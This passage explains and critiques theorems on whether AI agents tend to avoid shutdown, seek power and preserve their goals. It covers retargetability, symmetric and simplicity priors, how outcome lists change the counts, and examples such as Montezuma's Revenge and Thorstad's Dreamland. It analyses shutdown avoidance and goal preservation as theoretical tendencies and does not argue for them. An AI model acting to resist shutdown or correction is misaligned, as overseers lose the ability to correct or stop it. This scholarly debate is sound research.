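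The random chooser passes the test although it has no goal. It ignores the rewards and picks each outcome with probability 1/3, so it stays on with probability 2/3 under every setting. The first condition applies only to settings that favour S, and there are none here, so the random chooser trivially meets all three conditions for any n. A procedure that always stayed on would pass for the same reason. Passing the test is therefore no evidence that a procedure is steerable or has a goal.

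The Boltzmann-rational agent also illustrates this point. At T = 1, it shuts down with a probability above 99 per cent when shutdown has the highest reward. At T = 100, it barely responds to the rewards and shuts down with a probability of only 35 per cent in the same case, so staying on is more likely under all six arrangements. The majority grows because the agent responds less to its reward function. A large majority in this sense can therefore come from an agent that steers strongly towards many different outcomes or from one that hardly steers at all.

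Choosing an outcome at random is also different from acting at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare the first to driving to a randomly chosen destination and the second to turning the steering wheel at random. An agent that tossed a fair coin between shutting down and staying on would produce six ties in the table. In a game like Pac-Man, random moves would probably get the player killed early, while heading for a random final state would usually require surviving for a long time.

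The parameter also doesn't have to describe a goal. One of the paper's examples is a procedure that takes a number from 1 to 6, dies if the number is 1 and survives otherwise. Swapping 1 with each of the other five numbers shows that it is 5-fold retargetable. But in the same environment, a procedure could instead die on 1 to 5 and survive only on 6, which would reverse the majority. For procedures like these, the majority depends on how someone wrote the rule, not on how many options survival leaves open.

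Intermediate probabilities cause a further problem that pure maximisers don't have. Suppose a procedure chooses among three options, and its parameter is a number from 1 to 3:

| Setting | Option 1 | Option 2 | Option 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/6 | 1/2 |
| 3 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |

Option 1 is more likely than option 2 under two of the three settings, option 2 is more likely than option 3 under two, and option 3 is more likely than option 1 under two. Comparing options by which one most settings favour can therefore produce a cycle, so it can't always rank several options. No cycle can arise for a maximiser with a known reward function, because each option is either optimal or not, and the comparison between two options always favours the one that is optimal for more members of the orbit.

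### A learner as the procedure

The definition is most useful because f can describe the result of training. The parameter θ is then the reward function a developer supplies, and f(X | θ) is the probability that training on it produces an agent that ends up in X. Retargetability is a property of the training process, which produces any agents that seek power.

Turner and Tadepalli work out one case in full, a bandit problem in which a learner has 100 trials to choose among five actions with unknown rewards. One action is in S and four are in L. On most trials the learner takes the action that looks best so far, and with probability ε it explores. Each action always gives the same reward, so one try is enough to learn it. At the end, the learner commits to the action with the highest estimated reward.

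The learner goes wrong only if it never tries the best action, and the chance of this is at most (1 − ε/4)¹⁰⁰. With ε = 0.2, that is about 0.6 per cent. The learner is then likely to commit to the action in S only when that action has the highest reward, and swapping that reward with the reward of any of the other four actions makes it likely to commit to that other action instead. The learner is therefore 4-fold retargetable. Ignoring ties, it is more likely to commit to an action in L than to the one in S for at least four fifths of the reward functions in every orbit. With ε = 0.01, the bound on failure rises to 78 per cent, so this argument no longer works.

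Turner and Tadepalli expect that a procedure that approaches a retargetable one over time will show the same tendency after some finite time, under mild conditions. They have not proved this general version, and it is still open.

Exploration matters even more when some outcomes are hard to find. Suppose there are a trillion actions and all but two lead to shutdown. A learner with 100 trials will almost never discover those two. Moving the high reward to the outcomes they lead to makes no difference to what it learns, so the learner isn't retargetable, even though an optimal agent in the same environment would be.

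### Leaving the first room in Montezuma's Revenge

Turner and Tadepalli apply these ideas to Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which the player explores a temple and collects keys and other items. The game is hard for learning algorithms because rewards are rare. The player starts in a room with a key and locked doors, and Turner and Tadepalli ask which decision procedures tend to leave that room. They count over what the player ends up with rather than over opening moves, and this choice can reverse the conclusion.

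In the first version, the parameter assigns an arbitrary reward to every possible screen, and the agent cares only about the screen it sees after 1,000 steps. S contains the screens that it can reach without leaving the room. L contains those that it can reach only by leaving. L is far larger, since leaving opens up other rooms, more combinations of items and more possible scores. Each screen in S can swap rewards with many different screens in L, and the appendix proves that for an agent that maximises this reward, L has an n-fold majority, where

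n = (number of screens in L) ÷ (number of screens in S), rounded down.

The paper gives no number for this ratio. If there were 50 times as many screens in L, at least 50/51 of every orbit would favour leaving, apart from ties. An agent might leave, come back and end on a screen it could have seen without leaving. This doesn't weaken the result, because it only adds to the cases in which the agent leaves.

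Nobody would specify a reward for each screen separately, and most such reward functions would look like random noise. The second version therefore uses only four numbers, one value for each kind of item, and adds up the values of the items the agent holds at the end. If the agent stays in the first room, it can finish with the key or with nothing. If it leaves, it can finish with only a sword, only a torch or only an amulet. Swapping the key's value with that of each of the other three items gives n = 3, so if all four values are positive, a maximiser leaves the room for at least three quarters of every orbit.

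Both versions assume an agent that finds the best final screen, which in practice would mean searching every sequence of 1,000 moves. The argument for learning algorithms is less formal. Suppose an algorithm can explore the first room and the three rooms to its right, where there is a sword, and the items have different positive values. Turner and Tadepalli reason that if the trained agent stays in the first room, the key must be worth more than the sword. Swapping the two values then makes the agent fetch the sword, so the algorithm is simply retargetable away from the first room.

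This reasoning has a gap because, by the paper's own account, an agent that leaves can also finish with both the sword and a key. When both have positive values, the pair is worth more than the key alone, so a learner that found the best result would leave regardless of which item was worth more. It would never favour staying, and would pass the test as trivially as the random chooser does. The swap only matters for a learner that settles for one item, and whether an imperfect learner would respond to it as the paper describes depends on that learner's training.

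DQN, a deep-learning algorithm from 2015, fails the condition. Published results show it scoring zero in this game, from which Turner and Tadepalli infer that it never picks up even the first key. It therefore can't open a door and never receives a reward for any item. Whatever values a developer gives the four items, DQN receives zero reward throughout training and learns the same behaviour. No permutation of those values can make it leave, so in this test it resembles the procedure that always shuts down. Turner and Tadepalli expect Go-Explore, an algorithm that solved the game in 2021, to be more retargetable because it explores far more of the game.

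The paper describes this analysis as semi-formal, and no agents were trained for it. The paper proves its results for maximisers but infers its claims about DQN and Go-Explore from what other researchers had reported. Four different item values can be arranged in 24 ways, so a researcher could test these claims by training an agent on each arrangement and counting how many leave the room.

### Whether better algorithms are more retargetable

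Turner and Tadepalli speculate from the contrast between DQN and Go-Explore that more impressive learning algorithms tend to be more retargetable. They reason that learning algorithms are useful because they can train agents for many different tasks, which suggests that changing the reward function can steer the result towards many different outcomes. In 2022, they argued that training agents was not yet dangerous because the agents could not learn the long sequences of actions needed to stay active against their designers' wishes. If that is right, a tendency to avoid shutdown would appear as agents became more capable, even if developers specified the same goals as before.

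An algorithm that can't find the outcomes in L can't be steered towards them, so some competence is necessary. But it isn't sufficient, because a system that learns by imitating demonstrations could be highly skilled and still not respond to a reward function at all. Responding to the reward function during training is also different from adopting it as a goal. The paper includes this caveat in a footnote, and Turner later criticised his own results on this ground.

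The conclusion also needs a step from claims about settings to claims about systems. *The Veto Variable* (2026) describes the result as one about "generic tendencies across goal-space, not facts about any fixed agent". Thorstad treats the theorem as an extension of the one by Turner and colleagues, and thinks many of his objections to the original should also apply to it. The extension drops the assumption of optimal behaviour, one of the original's weak points, but still gives equal weight to every member of an orbit.

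### When some settings are not allowed

So far, the count has mostly included every permutation of a setting. But a developer may know in advance that some reward functions will never be used, and the definitions allow for this. If Θ contains only some of the possible settings, the count covers only the orbit of θ inside Θ, meaning the permuted versions of θ that also belong to Θ. The second condition then matters, because it rules out permutations that turn an allowed setting into a forbidden one.

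The three-outcome example shows how easily the guarantee can fail. In that example, B was a future of sorting parcels and C was a future of sweeping floors. The table gives the count for an average-optimal agent under different restrictions, with rewards of 10, 5 and 0.

| Allowed settings | Favour staying on | Favour shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| All six | 4 | 2 |
| Only those that rank parcels above floors | 2 | 1 |
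| Only those that rank shutdown above floors | 1 | 2 |
| Only those that rank shutdown first | 0 | 2 |

The first restriction leaves the ratio unchanged. Swapping A and C no longer works, since it turns (10, 5, 0) into the forbidden (0, 5, 10). But Definition 3.5 accepts any permutation, and shifting each reward one place to the right, with the last moving to the front, gives (0, 10, 5), which is allowed. The second restriction reverses the majority, even though it rules out only reward functions that rank sweeping floors above shutdown and doesn't require the agent to prefer shutdown to sorting parcels. A developer who could guarantee the second restriction would remove the theorem's support for the claim that most settings favour staying on.

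A single setting can have the same effect. If all four items in Montezuma's Revenge are worth zero, permuting their values changes nothing. An algorithm that tends to stay in the first room when it gets no reward will do so under every permutation of this setting, so the algorithm isn't even simply retargetable over any set of settings that includes this one. Turner and Tadepalli exclude the all-zero case from their analysis of learning algorithms for this reason. The exclusion is reasonable, since nobody would train an agent on a reward function that is zero everywhere, but the result depends on it.

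Restrictions can also come from training, which rules out goals that don't fit the rewards the agent received. In *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*, Krakovna and Kramar (2023) satisfy the second condition in this case by permuting only the rewards of states the agent never visited during training.

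## Which probability distributions over goals the results cover

Predicting what an agent will do requires probabilities, but a theorem about orbits gives only counts. Someone unsure of an agent's goal has some credence in each possible reward function, and according to Thorstad, these credences determine how confident that person should be that a given action is optimal. Counts over orbits translate exactly into statements about such probabilities for one class of distributions, and only loosely for others.

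### From counts to probabilities and back

A distribution over reward functions is symmetric if no permutation of the states changes it. For any two sets of options, S and L, the following statements are equivalent:

1. In every orbit, at least as many reward functions strictly favour L as strictly favour S.
2. Under every symmetric distribution, a randomly drawn reward function is at least as likely to strictly favour L as to strictly favour S.

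Statement 2 follows from statement 1. Suppose we draw a reward function R from a symmetric distribution and apply a permutation chosen uniformly at random. The result is equally likely to be any member of R's orbit, because the same number of permutations lead to each member. By statement 1, the result is at least as likely to favour L as S, whatever R is, and averaging over R preserves this inequality. Because the distribution is symmetric, the permuted reward function has the same distribution as R, so the inequality also holds for R.

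Statement 2 implies statement 1. A permutation only rearranges the members of an orbit, so the uniform distribution over any orbit is symmetric. Statement 2 therefore applies to it, and multiplying both probabilities by the size of the orbit gives the counts in statement 1.

The same argument works for an n-fold majority, in which at least n members favour L for each one that favours S. Under every symmetric distribution, L is then at least n times as likely to be favoured as S. In the three-outcome example, n is 2 for an average-optimal agent, so staying on is favoured with probability at least 2/3, ignoring ties.

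This proof is worked out here from the definitions, not taken from a publication. Lemma B.3 in the paper by Turner and colleagues that gives the IID results comes close to the proof's first half, since a distribution is symmetric exactly when its orbit has a single member. The equivalence concerns orbits of single reward functions. Turner and colleagues also count over the permuted versions of an asymmetric distribution, and those results go beyond statement 2.

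IID distributions are only part of the symmetric class. Suppose we assign the rewards 10, 5 and 0 to A, B and C in random order. The resulting distribution is symmetric, but the rewards aren't independent, since learning that A has the 10 reveals that B and C don't. If an agent tends to like everything or nothing, its rewards would be positively correlated, and their distribution could still be symmetric.

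Symmetry requires more than giving each state the same range of rewards. Let R(B) be uniform between 0 and 1, let R(C) always equal R(B), and let R(A) be R(B) + 0.1, wrapping around to 0 when it passes 1. Each reward on its own is uniform between 0 and 1, yet with probability 0.9, R(A) is the highest and shutdown is optimal. A permutation that swaps A and B changes this distribution, because it changes which of the two usually has the slightly higher reward.

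Turner and colleagues write that, without prior information, one should expect an arbitrary reward function to incentivise power-seeking under the conditions of their theorems. The equivalence makes this remark precise, provided that having no information means having a symmetric distribution. Two philosophers have since proposed different accounts of what it means to be ignorant of an agent's goals.

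### Tarsney's randomly generated agents

Tarsney works with decision trees that end in one of finitely many outcomes, at least three in number. Utilities lie between 0 and 1, and the agent maximises expected utility. He calls a utility function randomly generated if its distribution meets three conditions:

- It is symmetric in the sense above, with outcomes in place of states.
- It is regular, meaning that it rules nothing out. Any set of utility functions with a non-zero volume has a non-zero probability.
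- It gives probability zero to constant functions, since a system that values all outcomes equally has in effect no goals.

He makes no other assumptions, so the utilities need not be independent or evenly spread. A random agent has a randomly generated utility function and chooses at random between equally good options.

Each option in a tree leads to a set of lotteries, the probability distributions over outcomes that the agent could still bring about. Tarsney asks when one set is "larger" than another in a way that predicts choice. A ranking of options is weakly convergent if a random agent is at least as likely to choose the higher-ranked of two options as the lower, strictly convergent if the agent is more likely to choose the higher, and absolutely convergent if the agent chooses the higher with probability 1. Each definition must hold for every distribution over goals that meets the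 three conditions.

Weak convergence is equivalent to the orbit definition of "most". Suppose that in some orbit, twice as many functions favoured the lower-ranked option as the higher-ranked one. We could build a distribution that draws from that orbit 99 per cent of the time and otherwise draws all utilities independently and uniformly. This distribution is symmetric and regular and gives constant functions probability zero, but a random agent drawn from it would usually choose the lower-ranked option. So if a ranking is weakly convergent, no orbit can contain more functions that favour the lower-ranked option than the higher-ranked one. The regularity condition matters for strict convergence because it guarantees that an extra option is sometimes the best one.

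Tarsney's first four propositions cover four ways in which one set of lotteries can be larger than another.

| The larger set contains | A random agent chooses the larger set |
|---|---|
| All the smaller set's lotteries, and others (Proposition 1) | More often than not |
| All the smaller set's lotteries in its interior (Proposition 2) | With probability 1 |
| A relabelled copy of the smaller set, and other lotteries (Proposition 3) | At least half the time |
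| A relabelled copy of the smaller set in its interior (Proposition 4) | More often than not |

Proposition 1 holds because an agent with the larger set can do everything it could with the smaller one, and for some utility functions it can do better. If one option gives A for certain and another gives a choice between A and B, an agent that prefers B takes the second option and an agent that prefers A is indifferent. When ties between utilities have probability zero, a random agent therefore takes the second option three times in four.

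Proposition 2 holds for every utility function that doesn't rate all outcomes equally, not just for most of them. It applies when one set of lotteries lies in the interior of another, meaning that the agent could start from any lottery in the smaller set, shift a little probability from any outcome to any other, and still have a lottery in the larger set. An agent with a non-constant utility function can therefore improve on its best lottery in the smaller set by moving some probability from a worse outcome to a better one, so it strictly prefers the larger set. The result holds with probability one under any distribution that gives constant functions probability zero, whether or not the distribution is symmetric.

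For example, suppose one option gives each of three outcomes a probability of 1/3. The other lets the agent choose one outcome to receive 40 per cent and gives the other two 30 per cent each. Every agent with a non-constant utility function prefers the second option. Tarsney points out that, for options of this kind, such an agent would also accept some risk to get the one it prefers. Here, algebra shows that every such agent would accept any risk below 1 in 21 of ending up with its worst outcome instead.

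Tarsney accepts that nearly all choices involve trade-offs, so real agents will rarely if ever face options that meet this condition. Shutdown in the three-outcome example can't meet it, since an agent that ranks A above everything else can't improve on getting A for certain. Tarsney's treatment of survival is more favourable to his result because he models death differently. He supposes, "with a modicum of idealization", that a surviving agent could do nothing and so bring about the same lottery as its death would. Survival then offers everything that death does and typically more in every direction. He suggests that money, energy and computing power have a similar effect, though he calls that link more tenuous.

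Proposition 3 is closest to the theorems of Turner and colleagues, since it also requires the larger set to contain a relabelled copy of the smaller one. Tarsney shows with an example that it can't guarantee more than an even chance of the agent choosing the larger set. Going up gives outcomes 1, 2 and 3 the probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6. Going down lets the agent choose between (1/3, 1/2, 1/6) and (1/6, 2/3, 1/6). The first is the upper lottery with outcomes 1 and 2 swapped, so the lower branch contains a copy of the upper one and an additional lottery. The agent goes up if it prefers outcome 1 to outcome 2 and down if it prefers outcome 2, and these preferences are equally likely by symmetry. The additional lottery doesn't change this because it only benefits agents that would have gone down without it.

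### Options that power does not rank

Many pairs of options satisfy none of these four relations. No better measure of power could fix this, because Tarsney's Proposition 5 shows that no complete ranking of options is convergent, even in the weak sense.

His proof uses a choice between two kinds of control over ten outcomes. The first option lets the agent rule out any one outcome and gives each of the other nine a probability of 1/9. The second lets it raise any one outcome to 1/4 and leaves each of the rest at 1/12. An easy-to-please agent, which values nine outcomes at 1 and the tenth at 0, gets an expected utility of 1 from the first option by ruling out the tenth outcome, and 11/12 from the second. A hard-to-please agent, which values one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, gets 1/9 from the first option and 1/4 from the second.

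The easy-to-please functions form an orbit of ten members that all favour the first option, and the hard-to-please functions form another orbit of ten that all favour the second. A symmetric distribution can put nearly all its weight on either orbit. Predicting the agent's choice therefore requires information about how it values outcomes in general, even if not about which outcomes it values. Tarsney concludes that any notion of power that ignores how utility functions arise either leaves some options unranked or fails to predict choices.

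This matters less when an agent has a chance at what Tarsney calls absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with absolute power can choose any possible lottery, so no expected utility maximiser prefers another position to it, and near-absolute power is almost as attractive. Tarsney thinks we may learn relatively little from convergence in a world of many competing agents, where even the strongest can't hope for anything similar. He also gives no argument that the goals of actual AI systems will be randomly generated, or nearly so.

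### Gallow's independent desires

Gallow (2024), in *Instrumental Divergence*, also asks what a superintelligent agent would do if we knew nothing about its desires, but he samples the desires differently. A desire function assigns a number to each "world", a complete way things could turn out. Gallow counts desires as randomly sampled if every world has the same expected value, each world's value is as likely to exceed that expectation by a given amount as to fall short by it, and the values of different worlds are independent.

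Gallow assumes symmetry between high and low values, whereas Tarsney assumes symmetry between outcomes. Neither class of distributions contains the other, because Gallow requires independence, which Tarsney doesn't, but Gallow allows some worlds to have a wider spread of values than others. The table applies several distributions to the three-outcome example with an average-optimal agent, treating A, B and C as the worlds.

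| How A, B and C get their rewards | Unchanged by permutations | Sampled randomly (Gallow) | Staying on is optimal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently, uniform from 0 to 1 | Yes | Yes | 67% |
| 10, 5 and 0 in random order | Yes | No | 67% |
| Independently, A from −10 to 10, B and C from −1 to 1 | No | Yes | 52% |
| B from 0 to 1, C equal to B, A slightly higher nine times in ten | No | No | 10% |

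In Gallow's model, the probability that staying on is best is at least 50 per cent, because shutdown is best only if R(A) exceeds R(B), which has a probability of one half. Gallow's conditions guarantee only even odds for staying on, while permutation symmetry guarantees odds of two to one in this case.

Gallow's model settles a case that orbits leave open, the choice between A for certain and a fair coin flip that leads to B or C. By his Proposition 3, a random desire function is exactly as likely to favour one act over another as the reverse in any one-off decision. This holds in the coin case because his conditions treat unusually good and unusually bad values as equally likely, so the orbits that favour certainty offset those that favour the coin.

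If there are three or more acts and the values also follow a single normal distribution, the agent is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance (Proposition 4). The expected utility of an act is an average of the values of the worlds it might bring about, and averages over many worlds vary less than single values do. The expected utility of an act whose result is certain therefore varies most, which makes that act the most likely to be best and also the most likely to be worst. In Gallow's illustration, three acts that differ in this respect have probabilities of about 38, 33 and 29 per cent of being best. Each of n acts has a probability of at least 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ of being best, or 25 per cent when there are three. This bound assumes, as most of his argument does, that the agent may care about which act it performs as well as about the result.

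Gallow finds two more biases in multi-step decisions, one of which favours choices that allow more choices later. Suppose ten prizes are offered, one per day, and each day the agent can take that day's prize and end the game or wait for the next. Taking the first prize is one plan out of ten, so with IID desires the agent waits nine times in ten. This is the same option-keeping result, in a model without rewards at each step.

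The other bias is towards preserving desires. In Gallow's example, an agent that changes its desires will go on to choose a, and one that keeps them can choose between a and b. The agent compares one world in which its desires changed with the better of two worlds in which they didn't. This matches the three-outcome example, so IID values give a probability of 2/3 that the agent keeps its desires. He claims only that the agent is more likely than not to keep them, and only in decisions with roughly this structure. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) disputes this bias on a different ground, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals at all.

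Four of Bostrom's instrumental goals do not follow from Gallow's model: survival, cognitive enhancement, better technology and resources. Gallow suggests that the bias against chance may even work against enhancement and new technology, because their results are hard to predict. A bias towards keeping options open can also favour risking death. In his example, an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette with a one-in-six chance of death and, if it survives, face the same choice again. Playing opens up more later choices, so an agent with normally sampled desires is much more likely to play than to take the safe option.

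Gallow also warns against reading "more likely" as "likely". People asked for a number up to a billion are more likely to say 500,000,000 than 456,034, but very unlikely to say either. In a forum discussion of a draft, Gallow added that two of the biases he describes can favor opposite choices, since an early move that leads to more plans may also leave more to chance. He had no idea which bias would be stronger in a given decision. He identified his probability distribution over desires as the part a critic could object to, and asked which distribution the critic would use instead.

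### When some goals are likelier than their permutations

One answer to Gallow is to use a distribution that reflects what we know about designers and training. Under such a distribution, the members of an orbit will rarely be equally probable. An n-fold majority still gives a guarantee if the probabilities are not too uneven. The bound below follows from the definition by elementary arithmetic. Like the equivalence above, it is derived here and not taken from a publication.

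Suppose m members of an orbit favour S, so that at least n × m favour L, and suppose no member has more than k times the probability of any other. Let w be the smallest probability of any member. The members that favour L then have a total probability of at least n × m × w, and the members that favour S have at most m × k × w. Dividing one by the other gives

odds of L against S ≥ n/k.

If the same k applies in every orbit, averaging over the orbits gives the same odds for the whole distribution. Apart from ties, L therefore wins with probability at least n/(n + k). When k is 1, all members of an orbit are equally probable and the bound is again n/(n + 1). Once k reaches n, the bound no longer guarantees a majority.

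In the three-outcome example, n is 2. Suppose a developer's efforts make each arrangement that favours shutdown five times as probable as each one that favours staying on, so k is 5:

| | Arrangements | Weight of each | Total weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favour staying on | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| Favour shutdown | 2 | 5 | 10 |

Staying on is then optimal with probability 4/14, or about 29 per cent, which equals the bound of 2/(2 + 5). The theorem still holds, even though shutdown is more likely to be optimal.

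The bound describes the worst case. If the same factor of five favoured the other four arrangements, staying on would be optimal with probability 20/22. If we know k but not which arrangements are more probable, we can guarantee only the lower figure. If a distribution gives some members of an orbit zero probability, k has no upper limit and the bound guarantees nothing. This is why the majority could reverse when R(A) ranged from 0 to 2 and the other rewards only from 0 to 1.

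A larger n therefore makes the majority both larger and harder to overturn. For the average-optimal agent with 999 other places to settle, avoiding shutdown would stay in the majority even if the goals that favour shutdown were 900 times as probable as their permutations. With n = 2, a factor of two is enough to remove the guarantee.

A weaker assumption is also enough. It requires only that each member favouring S is at most k times as probable as each of the n partners favouring L that the permutations give it. It doesn't restrict how the rest of the orbit compares.

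### Simplicity priors

One alternative to treating all goals alike is a simplicity prior, which makes a goal less probable the longer its shortest description is. The description could be a computer program that outputs the rewards. Each additional bit halves the goal's weight, so a goal that takes 10 more bits to describe has 1/1,024 of the weight. This prior is not symmetric, because permuting a reward function can turn a short rule into a long list of exceptions.

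If each partner takes at most b more bits to describe than the original function, then k in the n/k bound is 2ᵇ, and the guaranteed odds are n/2ᵇ. The majority is guaranteed if b is less than log₂(n).

In a forum discussion of Turner's results, a reader asked whether they would hold under a prior of this kind. Another participant argued that they largely would, because a program for a permuted reward function could be the original function's program plus an instruction to permute it, which would add only a small constant number of bits. With 1,024 partners and 3 additional bits for each, the odds in favour of L would be at least 1,024/8, or 128 to 1.

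A critic replied that the program also has to specify which permutation to apply. A string of b bits can distinguish at most 2ᵇ possibilities, so picking out one of n permutations takes about log₂(n) bits. For 1,024 partners that is 10 bits, which brings the total to 13. The guaranteed odds become 1,024/2¹³, or 1 to 8. In general, with c bits for the instruction itself,

n/2^(c + log₂ n) = 1/2ᶜ.

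The n partners are each n times less probable than the argument had assumed, so having n of them gives no advantage.

Naming the permutations more cleverly doesn't help, because giving some of them shorter names means giving others longer ones. By Kraft's inequality, a standard result about codes, the sum of 1/2^length over all the names is at most 1 if no name is the beginning of another. The partners' combined weight, counted through descriptions of this kind, is therefore at most 1/2ᶜ of the original's.

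The participant accepted the correction and made the weaker claim that power-seeking would be at worst a little less probable than the alternative, and probably more likely than the bound guaranteed. The critic then objected that c is not small either. To find a permutation that meets the theorem's conditions, the program needs a representation of the whole environment, which could take well over 100 bits even for a very simple environment. At 100 bits, the guaranteed odds are 1 to 2¹⁰⁰. The participant retracted the claim and later marked the original argument as wrong, but still thought similar results would likely hold in practice, though the case for them was weaker and the effect probably smaller.

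The retraction leaves the question open because the failed argument gave only one way to describe a permuted function, and there may be shorter ones. For example, one reward function gives A a reward of 1 and everything else 0. Its permutations give the 1 to B or C instead, and the descriptions of all these functions are equally long if the names of the states are. Within this orbit, k is close to 1, so the full majority remains.

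A rule such as "one point for each dot eaten" covers every screen in Pac-Man in a few words, but for most of its permutations, the shortest description is about as long as the rule and the permutation combined. Specifying an arbitrary permutation of just 100 states takes about 525 bits. Specifying which of the other 99 states to swap with a given state takes fewer than 7 bits, but those bits cancel the advantage of having 99 possible swaps.

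A simplicity prior could also favour staying on more strongly than the count does, if the goals that are easiest to describe are ones an agent can pursue only while it is running. Checking this would require comparing the description lengths of the goals on each side, which depend on the language used. Changing the language can add or remove a fixed number of bits, and each bit can change k by a factor of two.

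## How the choice of states, features or actions changes the count

Counting over permutations removes the need to decide how large the rewards are or how they are distributed. But a permutation moves rewards around a list of states, and someone has to choose that list. Two people could list different states for the same robot in the same room, and most permutations may favor power-seeking under one list but not under the other.

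### An old problem about equal cases

Probability theory has a similar difficulty. Under the principle of indifference, we give equal probabilities to a set of cases if we have no reason to favour any of them. But we can often divide the possibilities into cases in more than one way. For a car of unknown colour, red gets a probability of 1/2 if the cases are "red" and "not red", but 1/3 if they are "red", "blue" and "anything else".

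The French mathematician Joseph Bertrand published a geometrical version in 1889, now known as Bertrand's paradox. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle whose corners lie on the circle. The answer is 1/3 if we pick the chord's two endpoints at random on the circumference, 1/2 if we pick its distance from the centre at random, and 1/4 if we pick its midpoint at random inside the circle. Each method treats a different set of cases as equally likely, and the question doesn't specify which set to use.

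Tarsney justifies permutation symmetry by a similar appeal to ignorance, in this case ignorance of an agent's goals. His symmetry condition applies to whichever finite set of outcomes we start with.

### Merging and splitting outcomes

In the three-outcome example, shutting down leads to A, and staying on lets the agent choose between B (sorting parcels) and C (sweeping floors). If the agent is average-optimal and all the rewards are different, each outcome has the highest reward in an equal share of the arrangements. The share that favours staying on is therefore the number of outcomes the agent can reach by staying on, divided by the total number of outcomes.

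Someone who sees no important difference between parcels and floors could merge B and C into a single outcome, "work". Someone else could notice that the robot can choose which of its four indicator lights to leave on when it shuts down, and divide A into four outcomes.

| List of outcomes | After shutdown | After staying on | Arrangements that favour staying on |
|---|---|---|---|
| B and C merged | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
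| Original list | 1 | 2 | 2/3 |
| A divided into four | 4 | 2 | 1/3 |

If B and C are merged, shutdown has the highest reward in half of the arrangements. If A is instead divided into four, four of the six outcomes are shutdown outcomes, so shutdown has the highest reward in two thirds of the arrangements.

One distribution over utilities can meet all of Tarsney's conditions on the original list, and another can meet all of them on the list of six, so the conditions don't settle which list to use. If ties have probability zero, a random agent stays on with probability 2/3 under the first distribution and 1/3 under the second. We can't claim ignorance in both senses at once, because if the six outcomes are interchangeable, shutdown as a whole offers the best of four utilities and is not interchangeable with sorting parcels.

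The choice of list also determines which differences a goal can depend on, so it is partly a claim about goals, even when it looks like a neutral description of the environment. Merging B and C excludes every reward function that gives parcels and floors different rewards, and splitting A adds reward functions that depend on the lights.

### Details the agent can't control

Listing more states adds options only if the agent can choose among them. The table below keeps the four lights but changes what determines which one stays on. It covers all 720 ways of assigning the rewards 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 to the six outcomes.

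| What determines the light | Favour staying on | Favour shutdown | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent chooses it | 240 | 480 | 0 |
| Chance, with each light equally likely | 528 | 144 | 48 |
| The same light always stays on | 480 | 240 | 0 |

If chance picks the light, shutting down is worth the average of four rewards, which is usually less than the better of the two rewards the agent can get by staying on. If the light is always the same, the other three shutdown outcomes still have rewards, but the agent can't reach them, so the ratio returns to the original two to one.

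Details the agent doesn't control can still remove a guarantee. Suppose one of the six outcomes has a reward of 1, the others have 0, and chance picks the light. Shutdown is better in four of the six arrangements, because a one-in-four chance of getting 1 is better than a certain 0. This orbit favours shutdown, while the orbit with rewards from 0 to 5 favours staying on, so neither option is better in most arrangements of every orbit. The coin toss between B and C caused the same problem for the original theorems.

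Describing shutdown in finer detail is therefore not enough to make most reward functions favor it. The agent must also be able to control those details, and its reward function must be able to assign them different rewards.

### Dreamland

Thorstad bases an objection on a case where the agent has this control. He starts with the toy environment that Turner and colleagues used, in which an agent can enter the room on its left, enter the one on its right or shut down permanently. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent can move from any state to any other in one step but can never leave. Each state corresponds to a harmless internal process, such as counting sheep.

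If the agent can also stay put in a Dreamland state, Dreamland contains a copy of everything the agent could do in either room. The theorem that favoured the rooms over shutdown now favours Dreamland over each room, at every discount rate. For an average-optimal agent, the majority can be very large. The two rooms have only four states that the agent can visit more than once. If Dreamland has 96 states and all the rewards are different, Dreamland has the highest reward among these 100 states in 96 per cent of arrangements, and the agent will go there to collect it.

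Thorstad uses this case to pose a dilemma:

1. A threat supports a claim of existential risk only if designers can't easily fix it.
2. The theorems imply that most reward functions favour entering Dreamland.
3. Real agents would either tend to enter Dreamland or not.
4. If they would, designers have an easy fix, because they can teach agents about Dreamland.
5. If they would not, the number of states behind an option is a poor guide to what agents do. The fact that shutdown is a single state then gives little reason to expect agents to avoid it.

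Agents might stay out of Dreamland because they recognise that its states are very similar and value them similarly. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for this response, but he thinks it gives up the way of counting that the shutdown result depends on.

In *What power seeking theorems do not show*, Thorstad accepts that a threat with an easy fix might help us see how other threats could arise. But he says this claim needs an argument that draws on the mathematics of the theorems, since otherwise the theorems contribute little.

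The best reply is that Dreamland is a different environment, not a new description of the old one. An agent in the shutdown state can do nothing, while an agent in Dreamland can choose among 96 futures. The theorems are about how options affect optimal choices, so it isn't a problem for them if adding options changes the result. On this reply, an agent that values all the Dreamland states equally is not a counterexample either. Its reward function is one of those counted, and most permutations of that function would give the Dreamland states different rewards. If we allowed only reward functions that give those states equal reward, Dreamland would count as a single outcome, as shutdown did.

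The fix is also harder to apply in the real world. Most reward functions favor Dreamland in the toy environment because the rooms are tiny. In the real world, an agent that stayed out of Dreamland could run the same sheep-counting processes on other computers. The outside world would then contain a copy of Dreamland and everything else, so most reward functions could again favor staying out.

But the reply makes the majority depend on goals that distinguish states most people would regard as interchangeable, which seems more damaging than the proposed fix. If we think real agents would treat 96 ways of counting sheep as one outcome, we have to ask whether they would also group together the states that give survival its majority. Pac-Man has thousands of possible final screens, many of which differ only in which dots are left. For an agent that cares only whether Pac-Man is alive, survival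 and death count as one outcome each. To keep the majority, a defender of the theorems needs evidence about which differences real agents care about, and counting permutations can't provide it.

### Counting actions or counting outcomes

The same game can produce opposite results without any change to its states. Turner and Tadepalli give an example from the opening of Montezuma's Revenge, where the player can go up, down, left or right, or jump. They suppose that every opening move except going down the ladder leads to death.

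One procedure attaches a reward to each opening move and makes the move with the highest reward. There are 120 ways to assign five different rewards to the five moves. Going down has the highest reward in 24 of them, and a fatal move has it in the other 96. That is four times as many, so the procedure is 4-fold retargetable towards death.

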